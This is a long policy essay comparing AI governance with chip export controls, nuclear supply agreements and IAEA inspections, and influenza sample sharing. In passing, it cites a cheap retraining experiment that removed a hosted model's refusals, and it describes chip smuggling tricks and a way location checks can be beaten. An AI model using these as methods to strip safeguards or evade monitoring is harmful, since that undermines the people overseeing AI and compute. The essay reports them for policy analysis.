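A tester that needs access to a developer's next model may be tempted to soften its report on the current one. The temptation is strongest when a result would embarrass a single company. AISI's finding that Astra can break into a network is alarming, but it is also good publicity for Astra's capabilities. A developer would be less pleased by a finding that its safeguards are much weaker than its rivals'. In December 2025 the British government announced that protection "still varies across companies" without naming the weakest. It may have withheld the name to avoid helping attackers or to avoid offending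 the developer, and readers cannot tell which.

Public money does not remove this pressure, since AISI has plenty of it and still lost access. Private evaluators are more exposed, because developers can limit what they see or stop using them. Six companies promised third-party evaluations in a White House accord in September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), but the accord is voluntary. With CAISSI, critics worry more that the White House could mute findings the technology industry dislikes. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The European AI Office has less reason to hold back for fear of losing access, because a developer cannot lawfully shut it out over an unwelcome report.

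## Advanced chips in exchange for security commitments

The United States sets duties for recipients of AI chips before exporters ship them, and afterwards has to find out whether the recipients meet those duties. It cannot cut off a chip in a foreign data centre the way a developer can cut off a government tester from a hosted model within minutes. As with Fable 5, the US government acts as the supplier, though Nvidia and other companies make the chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does most of the work.

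### What an export licence asks

An exporter that applies for a licence tells BIS who is buying the chips, who will use them, how many there are and what they are for. BIS can refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions, such as keeping the chips at a named address or turning away certain customers. The exporter must tell the other parties about the conditions that bind them, much as under a flow-down clause. Breaking a condition violates export law and can lead to fines, criminal charges or a ban on future purchases.

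Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were going.

Suppose a Jordanian hospital group gets a licence for 200 chips to read X-rays, then rents half of them out at night to a company it has never vetted. An inspector who counted the chips would find all 200 in the right building. To detect the breach, someone would have to check who logged in and how much computing they used.

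### Vetted data centres

In October 2024 BIS created the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, a faster route for supplying data centres abroad. After an operator went through one thorough review, exporters could supply it without a separate licence for each order. BIS said operators would get predictable supplies "in return for their commitment to fulfill U.S. national security requirements".

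The rule in the Federal Register (2024) required an operator to list its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it, and to disclose any dealings with organisations on US sanctions and export blacklists. The operator also had to explain how it guarded the building, which employees could reach the machines, how it kept logs, how much computing power each use required, and how it kept banned vendors out of its supply chain. The operator's government had to give the US government assurances about the safe use of the technology.

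BIS set the remaining duties in an approval letter, which could require an operator to deny access to people working for blacklisted organisations and to limit the computing power it sold to countries of concern. Operators had to report every six months and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Companies that re-exported chips to these operators reported quantities and values on the same schedule, so BIS could compare the two sets of figures.

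The programme came closer to a reciprocal obligation than an ordinary licence does, because the operator received a lasting benefit in return for its commitments. But an operator that kept every promise had no evident claim if BIS later changed the rules, as it did in November 2026 when it abolished the authorisation.

### The AI Diffusion rule

BIS made a much more ambitious attempt in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while China and other countries under arms embargoes would still be barred. Most countries fell in between, each capped at the equivalent of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027.

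Countries and companies could gain access to more chips by making security commitments. A government in the middle tier could double its country's cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes two kinds of status for which companies could qualify individually. A company based in an allied country that met high security standards could become a universal validated end user and build data centres in many countries under one authorisation. It had to keep at least three quarters of its computing power in allied countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. A company based in a middle-tier country could become a national validated end user, with its own allowance that rose to about 320,000 chips over two years.

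The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The administration said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). Industry and several partner countries had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally removed it eighteen months after the announcement.

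The caps were crude because countries started with the same allowance regardless of how careful they were. But a government could read in advance what it would get for which commitments. After May 2025 it had to negotiate, which favored countries with a lot of money to invest.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates began with a deal between companies. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the two signed an assurance agreement developed with the U.S. and Emirati governments. G42 agreed to protect the technology, screen customers and remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Microsoft said it could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 violated the agreement.

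This made Microsoft the first to enforce the agreement. It had advantages over BIS, including a seat on G42's board and staff who run some of the data centres, but it also had an investment to protect. Microsoft later said it had obtained licences for chips in the Emirates equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s under the Biden administration, and to another 60,400 A100s in September 2025.

The United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a broader framework in May 2025, with plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Journalists reported that the deal could involve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. The UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and prevent diversion, the illegal transfer of chips to others. It also promised to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those it would get at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department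 let G42 buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements.

BIS went further in July 2026 by moving the Emirates into a group of mostly close allies. The Emirati government, eight American companies and those companies' local subsidiaries can now receive advanced chips without a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that G42 and its subsidiary Core42 got the same right for 270 days. They must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Other Emirati companies still need a licence unless BIS approves them individually after weighing their compliance record and US interests. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls this process undefined.

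Approved companies must still follow BIS's controls on dangerous end uses and end users, which since November have included a limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

Most of the evidence on how well the Emirates has complied comes from the United States, the supplier. BIS called the country a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and said it keeps an export control officer there. In the same rule, BIS praised more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Neither government appears to have published inspection results, so outsiders cannot tell whether compliance or investment did more to earn the Emirates its new status.

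Saudi Arabia's deal resembled the Emirati one at first. Humain, a state-backed AI company, got the same allowance of 35,000 chips on the same day as G42, and it also had to meet security and reporting requirements. The kingdom raised its US investment pledge to nearly $1 trillion. But the July rule covered only the Emirates, so it gave Humain no licence-free access. BIS cited the Emirates' military partnership with the United States and the Emirates' promises to protect American technology, but did not publish a list of steps Saudi Arabia could take to earn the same treatment.

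### Duties that serve security and duties that serve trade

These deals mix protections against misuse with terms that would make commercial sense even if nobody ever misused a chip.

| Duty | Effect on misuse | Benefit to American trade |
|---|---|---|
| Screen customers and limit remote users | Direct, if the operator knows who is behind each account | Little |
| Accept on-site reviews | Direct, though a visit shows only what is there that day | Little |
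| Remove Chinese equipment | Some, because it closes one path for leaks | Removes a competitor |
| Become an American company | Some, because US courts and regulators gain power over the owner | Brings business and possibly tax revenue |
| Invest in US data centres | Almost none | Direct |

An investment pledge may weaken the security duties. If BIS finds that a customer has failed to screen its users, suspending the customer's chip supply could also put billions of dollars of American construction at risk, so an official might prefer a quiet warning.

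In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security published conditions for the sales in January 2026. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen its own customers and keep the chips from military use. For each product, the exporter may send China no more than half the volume it sells in the United States, and it has to certify that American customers will not face shortages.

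The volume limit slows China's growth in computing power somewhat, but it mainly protects American buyers from a shortage. The 25 per cent payment does not prevent misuse. The ban on military use matters most for security but is the hardest to check, because US officials can visit a Chinese buyer only with Beijing's cooperation.

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, is more plainly about trade. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models, applications and security measures for foreign buyers, and the government supports the proposals it selects with financing and diplomacy. The companies must still obey export controls, so a foreign ministry that buys a package takes on any duties attached to the export licence. The order itself adds no inspections.

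### Renting chips from abroad

Chinese companies can rent advanced chips in Malaysia instead of smuggling them. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of several cloud companies, including Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide in early 2024, and that much of it served Chinese companies.

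BIS tried to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites from TechCrunch.

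The exporter has to obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre does not provide it, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Nvidia therefore has a reason to request the evidence, and data centres that want more chips have a reason to supply it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator also needs its own licence if, after delivery, it begins to sell more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies. Operators that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

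BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems. It counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster across sites. But a Chinese developer could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any operator exceeding the limit. Chips scattered this way are much less useful for training one large model, though they could still run many copies of a trained one.

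The rule also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports listing the parties, the destination, and the type and number of chips. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status under its export rules, so a recipient in Jakarta that has done nothing wrong may lose access because its government is lax.

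### Pax Silica

The United States has also tried to get its partners to help protect chips. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on technology supply chains. The United States signed the group's San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, along with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

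The signatories committed to less than the stronger protection against theft and illicit transfer that Business Today reported. In the text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they define sensitive technologies partly by the harm that theft or illicit transfer would do, reaffirm the importance of cooperating on enforcement, and call protection "a shared endeavor". The text does not require any government to open an investigation, hand over customs records or admit an inspector, and it provides no consequence for a government that does nothing. The signatories left the practical work to new working groups, including one on security and resilience.

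Signing did not get Singapore better access either. On 16 November, one day after it signed, BIS released the rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips there. The two steps are compatible, since a country can be a sincere partner and still have a smuggling problem. But neither document includes a schedule for lifting the requirement, and Singapore's government could fairly ask what it would have to do to get it lifted.

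In August, the State Department sought to commit up to $50 million to a system for recording the origin of AI-related goods and the credentials of those who ship them. The system will start with a trial in Panama's ports and customs offices, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Its stated purpose is to speed up shipping, but reliable records of who handled each shipment would also help investigators trace missing chips.

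### Smuggling and the people who look for it

Criminal cases give some idea of how chips are smuggled. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people with sending 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The next month they described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. They said its members had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to an American server maker over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors alleged that the group had set out dummy servers to fool inspectors after the real ones had gone to China.

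Court cases reveal only the smugglers who were caught. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The estimate is very uncertain, but even the low figure is 25 times the number of chips in the first case.

The United States sends officials to check on exported chips, as it does with some weapons, but it has few officials to send. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That officer also had to check machine tools, aircraft parts and other controlled goods. Data-centre visits take preparation, and some of the servers an officer counts may be dummies.

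Power use is harder to fake, because ten thousand H100s in standard eight-chip servers can draw more than 12 megawatts at full load, while dummy servers draw almost nothing. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their AI chip imports and their power use, which would let officials compare the two. A low reading would help the lone officer decide which site to inspect first, though it would not prove smuggling, because the chips might be idle.

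Enforcement also depends on whether officials in the supplying country want it. According to Business Today, in November Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of moving Nvidia chips to China, the third time he had authorised such action that year. Commerce Secretary Lutnick reportedly opposed the crackdown.

### What a chip could prove about its location

Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would require advanced chips to verify their own location. Nvidia has developed optional software that customers could use for this. The most promising method relies on the speed of light.

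1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the signed reply after 5 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is over 2,500 kilometres from Singapore. A chip cannot fake being closer than it is, because the signal would have to travel faster than light.

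A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the chip may have moved or the local network may be congested. If no reply comes, the chip may be broken, switched off or smuggled. A missed check is therefore better treated as grounds for an inspection than as proof of a breach. A licence could require the operator to produce the chip within, say, two weeks. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in another device near the server.

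Location checks would have made the dummy servers pointless, because a dummy has no key to sign with. They would not catch the Jordanian hospital that rents out its chips at night, or a data centre in Johor that sells too much computing power to a company in Beijing, because those chips would pass every test. Detecting these breaches requires customer records and someone with the right to read them.

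## Nuclear supply in exchange for inspection

The United States has few officials abroad to check on exported AI chips, but a permanent international inspectorate checks nuclear material, and nearly every country has accepted its visits by treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed to inspection in return for help with nuclear power and a promise from the countries that already had nuclear weapons to disarm.

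### The treaty bargain

President Eisenhower proposed an early version of this exchange in his Atoms for Peace speech at the United Nations in December 1953. Governments that held uranium and other fissionable material would give some of it to an international agency, which would guard it and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 but never became the store of material that Eisenhower described. Suppliers mostly sold reactors and fuel directly to other countries, and the agency's main job became checking that the buyers used them peacefully.

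The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and divides its members into two groups. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states. Four of the treaty's articles contain most of the bargain between the two groups.

- **Article II:** non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.
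- **Article III:** they accept IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspection that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. All members promise to supply them with nuclear material and specialised equipment only under IAEA safeguards.
- **Article IV:** all members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promise to help each other obtain equipment, materials and knowledge.
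- **Article VI:** all members promise to negotiate in good faith on an early end to the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

Many non-nuclear-weapon states hold that the nuclear-weapon states have not kept Article VI. More than fifty years on, all five still have their weapons and are modernising them, and they have never begun joint negotiations on giving them up. The United States and Russia signed treaties to reduce their arsenals, but these have lapsed. Russia stopped allowing inspections under the last one, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The treaty expired in February 2026.

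The nuclear-weapon states reply that the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to roughly 12,000, and that Article VI is a promise to negotiate, with no deadline for finishing. The International Court of Justice held in a 1996 advisory opinion that states must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but it could not set a deadline for doing so.

Verification is just as one-sided. IAEA inspectors count the fuel in a Belgian reactor, but nobody counts American warheads on behalf of the treaty's other members. A non-nuclear-weapon state that considers Article VI broken also has no proportionate response. It can leave the treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but leaving would alarm its neighbours and probably end its nuclear imports. In 2017, 122 states protested instead by voting for a new treaty that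 bans nuclear weapons, but no country that has these weapons has joined it.

### A 123 agreement, step by step

The NPT leaves the terms of each sale largely to the supplier. American companies can export reactors, their critical parts or fuel only if the United States has an agreement with the recipient's government under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* lists nine requirements for such an agreement. For a non-nuclear-weapon state, they amount to the following:

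1. The agreed controls cover everything supplied, and any plutonium or enriched uranium made with it, for as long as the recipient has it. They continue even if the agreement ends.
2. The recipient keeps all its peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, wherever it came from.
3. It uses nothing supplied for a nuclear explosive, for research on one, or for any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand everything back if the recipient explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement.
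5. The recipient passes nothing on without American consent.
6. It protects the material physically, for example against theft.
7. It does not enrich or reprocess the material without prior American approval.
8. It stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium only in places the United States has approved in advance.
9. If it receives sensitive technology, anything it builds with that technology falls under the same rules.

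The seventh requirement matters most in current disputes. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors generally need a share below 5 per cent and weapons typically about 90 per cent, but the same machines can produce both. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or a bomb. The United States sometimes approves such work in advance, as it did for reprocessing in Japan.

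These duties continue to apply to the material each time it changes form. Suppose a country buys an American reactor and fuels it with uranium from Kazakhstan. The plutonium that forms in the fuel comes under American consent rights, because an American reactor produced it.

*Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) describes the approval process. The State Department negotiates the agreement and assesses the risk that the recipient will build weapons. The president must declare in writing that the agreement poses no unreasonable risk. Congress then has 90 days in session to review the agreement, which takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution. If the president has exempted the recipient from any of the nine requirements, Congress must vote in favour of the agreement. No comparable process applied to Anthropic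 in June 2026, when a letter from one cabinet secretary was enough to suspend its exports.

A 123 agreement permits nuclear trade but does not guarantee any, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still has to license each export. If the United States stops supplying for political reasons, the recipient must keep the agreed controls on what it already has. The case for this one-sided duty is that plutonium stays dangerous long after a dispute between governments, and that a recipient that wanted a bomb would have a reason to provoke a dispute if the controls ended with the supply.

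The right to have material returned is probably the hardest penalty to use, because used fuel is intensely radioactive and has to travel in heavy shielded casks, and a government that had just tested a weapon would have to let the casks leave. Ending future supplies is more realistic. Since 1978, American law has provided for a halt in exports to a country that tests a nuclear device or violates its IAEA safeguards agreement. A halt would hurt a country whose reactors depend on American fuel far more than one with other suppliers.

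### Counting the material

Under a comprehensive IAEA safeguards agreement, the recipient's government keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the agency. Inspectors compare those reports with each plant's own records, count and measure a sample of the material, and use seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it between visits. At each stocktake they calculate one figure:

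material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 2,000 kg of uranium, receives 900 kg and ships 850 kg. It should have 2,050 kg left. If the stocktake finds 2,047 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, but it may also be dust in the pipes or an error in the scales. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is larger than ordinary measurement error would explain.

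Accounting for nuclear material works well at most power reactors, where the fuel comes in large assemblies with serial numbers, but less well at plants that handle powders and liquids. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb. At a large reprocessing plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent would be 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors can reduce the uncertainty with more frequent stocktakes and more cameras, but suppliers still have good reason to want few such plants.

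Accounting also depends on what the government has declared. Iraq was a member of the NPT and accepted regular inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors learned that it had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that a country can add to the first. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) explains that the protocol lets inspectors visit places that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, such as a workshop that makes centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can also go at short notice, ask for access to undeclared sites, and take samples from the surroundings, where a few particles can reveal enrichment. The government must also report more of its research and imports. By September 2026, 144 states had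 ratified an Additional Protocol.

The IAEA cannot punish anyone, but, as Wasil and colleagues explain, its board can report a country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are also the five nuclear-weapon states.

Iran's case shows how much the exchange depends on politics. An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors then confirmed violations. After years of sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its programme and accept extensive inspections in exchange for other governments lifting sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits at first, but reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified, and in 2021 it stopped applying its Additional Protocol. The inspectors could verify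 Iran's compliance but could not make the United States keep its commitments.

### India's peaceful explosion

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor called CIRUS. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States had supplied heavy water to run it, both on India's promise of peaceful use. India had not joined the NPT, and inspectors had no right to check the reactor. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", a term that was more plausible then than it is now because American and Soviet engineers had been trying out nuclear explosives for digging canals and releasing gas. But Canada had warned India that an explosion would put their cooperation at risk, and it ended that cooperation after the test.

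The promise failed partly because it relied on the word "peaceful", which each side could define for itself. The third requirement of a 123 agreement avoids this by ruling out any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. Agreements on AI have a similar weakness when they allow "defensive" use. A company that breaks into a criminal gang's server to delete stolen files may call this defence. A clear agreement would forbid any intrusion into systems the recipient does not own.

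The test also showed that one careful supplier could achieve little if others sold the same equipment without conditions. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and published common export guidelines in 1978. Their Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, made comprehensive IAEA safeguards a general condition of supply in 1992. This shut out India because it would not open its weapons programme to inspectors. The guidelines are not legally binding, and some recipients complain that a club of exporters is limiting the access that Article IV promised them.

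In 2008 the group exempted India from that condition, at the urging of the United States. India promised to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, put the civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol and continue its halt on nuclear tests. Supporters said this would let inspectors into reactors they had never been able to visit. Critics answered that India could now import fuel for its power stations and save its own uranium for weapons. They also objected that India, which had refused to join the treaty, was getting much the same trade as members that had given up nuclear weapons.

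Both arguments have merit, but the exemption made the group's rule look negotiable for a large enough customer. The United States gained less trade than it had hoped. According to the Arms Control Association, no American company has sold India a reactor since the exemption. The association also says that critics have faulted India's Additional Protocol for being weaker than the standard one.

### The Emirates and terms for the neighbours

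The United Arab Emirates accepted stricter terms than American law requires. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its territory. American officials and members of Congress came to call this promise the "gold standard", a term that often also includes an Additional Protocol.

The Emirates gave up little in practice by making the promise. The country planned only a few reactors, which a South Korean company later built at Barakah, and it could buy enriched fuel abroad for far less than it would have spent on its own enrichment plant. The greater risk was political, because a neighbour might hold out and get a better deal.

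The Emirati negotiators protected themselves with a clause in the agreed minute, a document attached to the agreement. The United States confirmed that the terms would be no less favourable than those it gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If it ever gave a neighbour better terms, it would supply the details on request and consult the Emirates about amending the agreement to match. The clause guarantees only a consultation, so it does not let the Emirates start enriching as soon as a neighbour does. Even so, such a clause makes strict terms easier to accept early. A hospital group that agreed to heavy monitoring of its AI system could ask the developer for a similar one.

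### The Saudi agreement

Neighbouring Saudi Arabia negotiated with the United States for more than a decade and refused both the Additional Protocol and a ban on enrichment. The two countries signed a 123 agreement in July 2026 that requires neither. It is due to run for 30 years, and it came a year after the first of the American chip agreements with both Gulf states.

The agreement provides for a two-year joint study of enrichment. If both governments then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could enrich material covered by the agreement to 5 per cent, and to 20 per cent after a second study. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so the higher limit carries much more risk.

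The United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated a bilateral inspection agreement for the IAEA to carry out, instead of the Additional Protocol. It would cover only sites where the two countries work together. Inspectors could enter a covered site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there. If a visit left a question open, the two governments would consult the IAEA about how to resolve it, but inspectors would apparently gain no right to visit an undeclared site elsewhere.

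Critics of the US-Saudi nuclear agreement point to Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's 2018 statement that if Iran developed a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) cites a September intelligence assessment that the kingdom has not ruled out nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association says there is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has violated the NPT, but it opposes the deal and wants Congress to have the details of two confidential side letters made public.

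War on the Rocks' *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026) gives a more favourable reading. The study has to weigh the risk of proliferation as well as the economics. It also covers conversion, the step that turns uranium into feed material for enrichment, so Saudi Arabia should not be able to build up a large stock of that material while the study continues. These terms are better than the press had reported, but they concern plants the United States will know about. They do little about undeclared sites, and Iraq's secret programme was the reason for the Additional Protocol.

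Supporters of the deal also argue that Russia or China would otherwise supply Saudi Arabia with fewer conditions. Saudi Arabia has sought bids for its first two power reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, so it does have alternatives for reactors. The argument is weaker for enrichment. Russia and China both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines since 2011 have called for an Additional Protocol or a comparable arrangement before anyone exports enrichment technology, and neither has supplied it to Saudi Arabia. If the United States sets the guidelines aside for its own sale, it will find it harder to hold Russia and China to them.

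President Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. He had already announced that it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. According to AP's *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* (2026), the announcement surprised the Saudis, who want a clear path to Palestinian statehood first. The condition does not appear in the agreement, but a 123 agreement never obliges the United States to supply a reactor, so Saudi Arabia could keep every written promise and still not receive one.

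On 3 December, *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, predicted that the agreement would take effect later that month. Under the rules Kerr and Nikitin describe, the 90-day count restarts if Congress adjourns for the last time before the count is complete. A delay would therefore leave the review to the new Congress, in which Democrats won both chambers in November. Congress could still pass a law setting conditions on exports after the agreement takes effect, as it once did for China. The Emirates would have grounds to ask for the consultation it secured in 2009.

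### What carries over to AI

Writers on AI policy have often taken nuclear control as a model, most visibly in proposals for an AI agency like the IAEA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear control and collects the common objections to the analogy. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI has uses across the whole economy. It is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the development, the technology changes quickly, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

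The most damaging objection to the nuclear analogy is that model weights can be copied. Fissile material is scarce and slow to produce, and if someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, a stocktake will show that it is missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so a stocktake would not reveal the theft. A right of return would also be nearly worthless, because a recipient could send back the file and keep a copy.

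Consent before alteration is also much harder to enforce for AI models. An enrichment plant takes years to build and needs specialised equipment that suppliers can watch for, while a little retraining can undo a model's refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that did this to a hosted model with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The experiment used OpenAI's retraining service, so the company could at least have inspected the examples or refused the job, but a developer has no such opportunity when someone retrains downloaded weights.

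Chips are a better match for uranium, since few companies make the best ones and an inspector can count them. Hatz describes Chips for Peace, a proposal modelled on Eisenhower's speech, in which participating states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and restrict essential inputs to states that stay out. But counting chips does not show an inspector what they computed, whereas sampling uranium shows how far it has been enriched. Gomes wants chips that can attest to the kind of work they do. This would help, but the many chips already in use lack the feature.

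Gomes also argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and models they run themselves, where nobody can monitor them. The smuggling cases show that some buyers do this, but not how many others gave up or accepted the rules, so we can't tell from them whether restriction increases the total danger. The argument does support offering recipients something worth having in return for inspection, as Atoms for Peace did.

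Hosting a model avoids much of the copying problem because the supplier never hands the model over. Press reports describe a similar plan for Saudi enrichment, in which the United States would build and run a "black box" plant that Saudi staff could not look inside. The Arms Control Association warns that knowledge could still leak, and that Saudi Arabia might seize the plant if relations broke down. A developer that put its weights in a foreign data centre would face the same risks, but it could at least try to erase the weights remotely.

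Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because learning that a nuclear rule would fail for AI is informative. This seems right, provided that people check the differences before they copy the rule. Wasil and colleagues conclude more generally, from five arms and export agreements, that promises need verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, while a party to it, ran a weapons programme that stayed secret until defectors revealed it.

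The politics of nuclear control may carry over to AI more easily than the technology. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. According to research that Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and rivals will see AI proposals as unfair if they lock in one country's lead. Countries without frontier models could make the same complaint that non-nuclear-weapon states make about Article VI. Before accepting inspections, they could ask for a date by which the leading AI powers would meet their own obligations, and for inspectors in those powers' data centres too.

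## Influenza virus samples in exchange for vaccines

Many countries without nuclear weapons feel they accepted specific duties in return for vague promises. Indonesia had a similar complaint about influenza viruses in 2007. The World Health Organization (WHO) eventually responded with standard contracts, some of which state what share of its vaccine a company must provide.

### Indonesia stops sending samples

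Since the 1950s, laboratories around the world have sent influenza samples to a network that WHO coordinates. Scientists in the network track how the viruses change and prepare vaccine strains, which manufacturers used to get for free. A country that sent samples had no claim to a vaccine made from them.

H5N1 bird flu made these terms harder to accept. The virus killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, and by the end of 2006 it had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, then learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without her government's permission. If the virus began to spread easily between people, rich countries would buy most of the world's vaccine, and Indonesians might go without a vaccine developed from their own patients' samples. Early in 2007 Indonesia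 stopped sending H5N1 samples.

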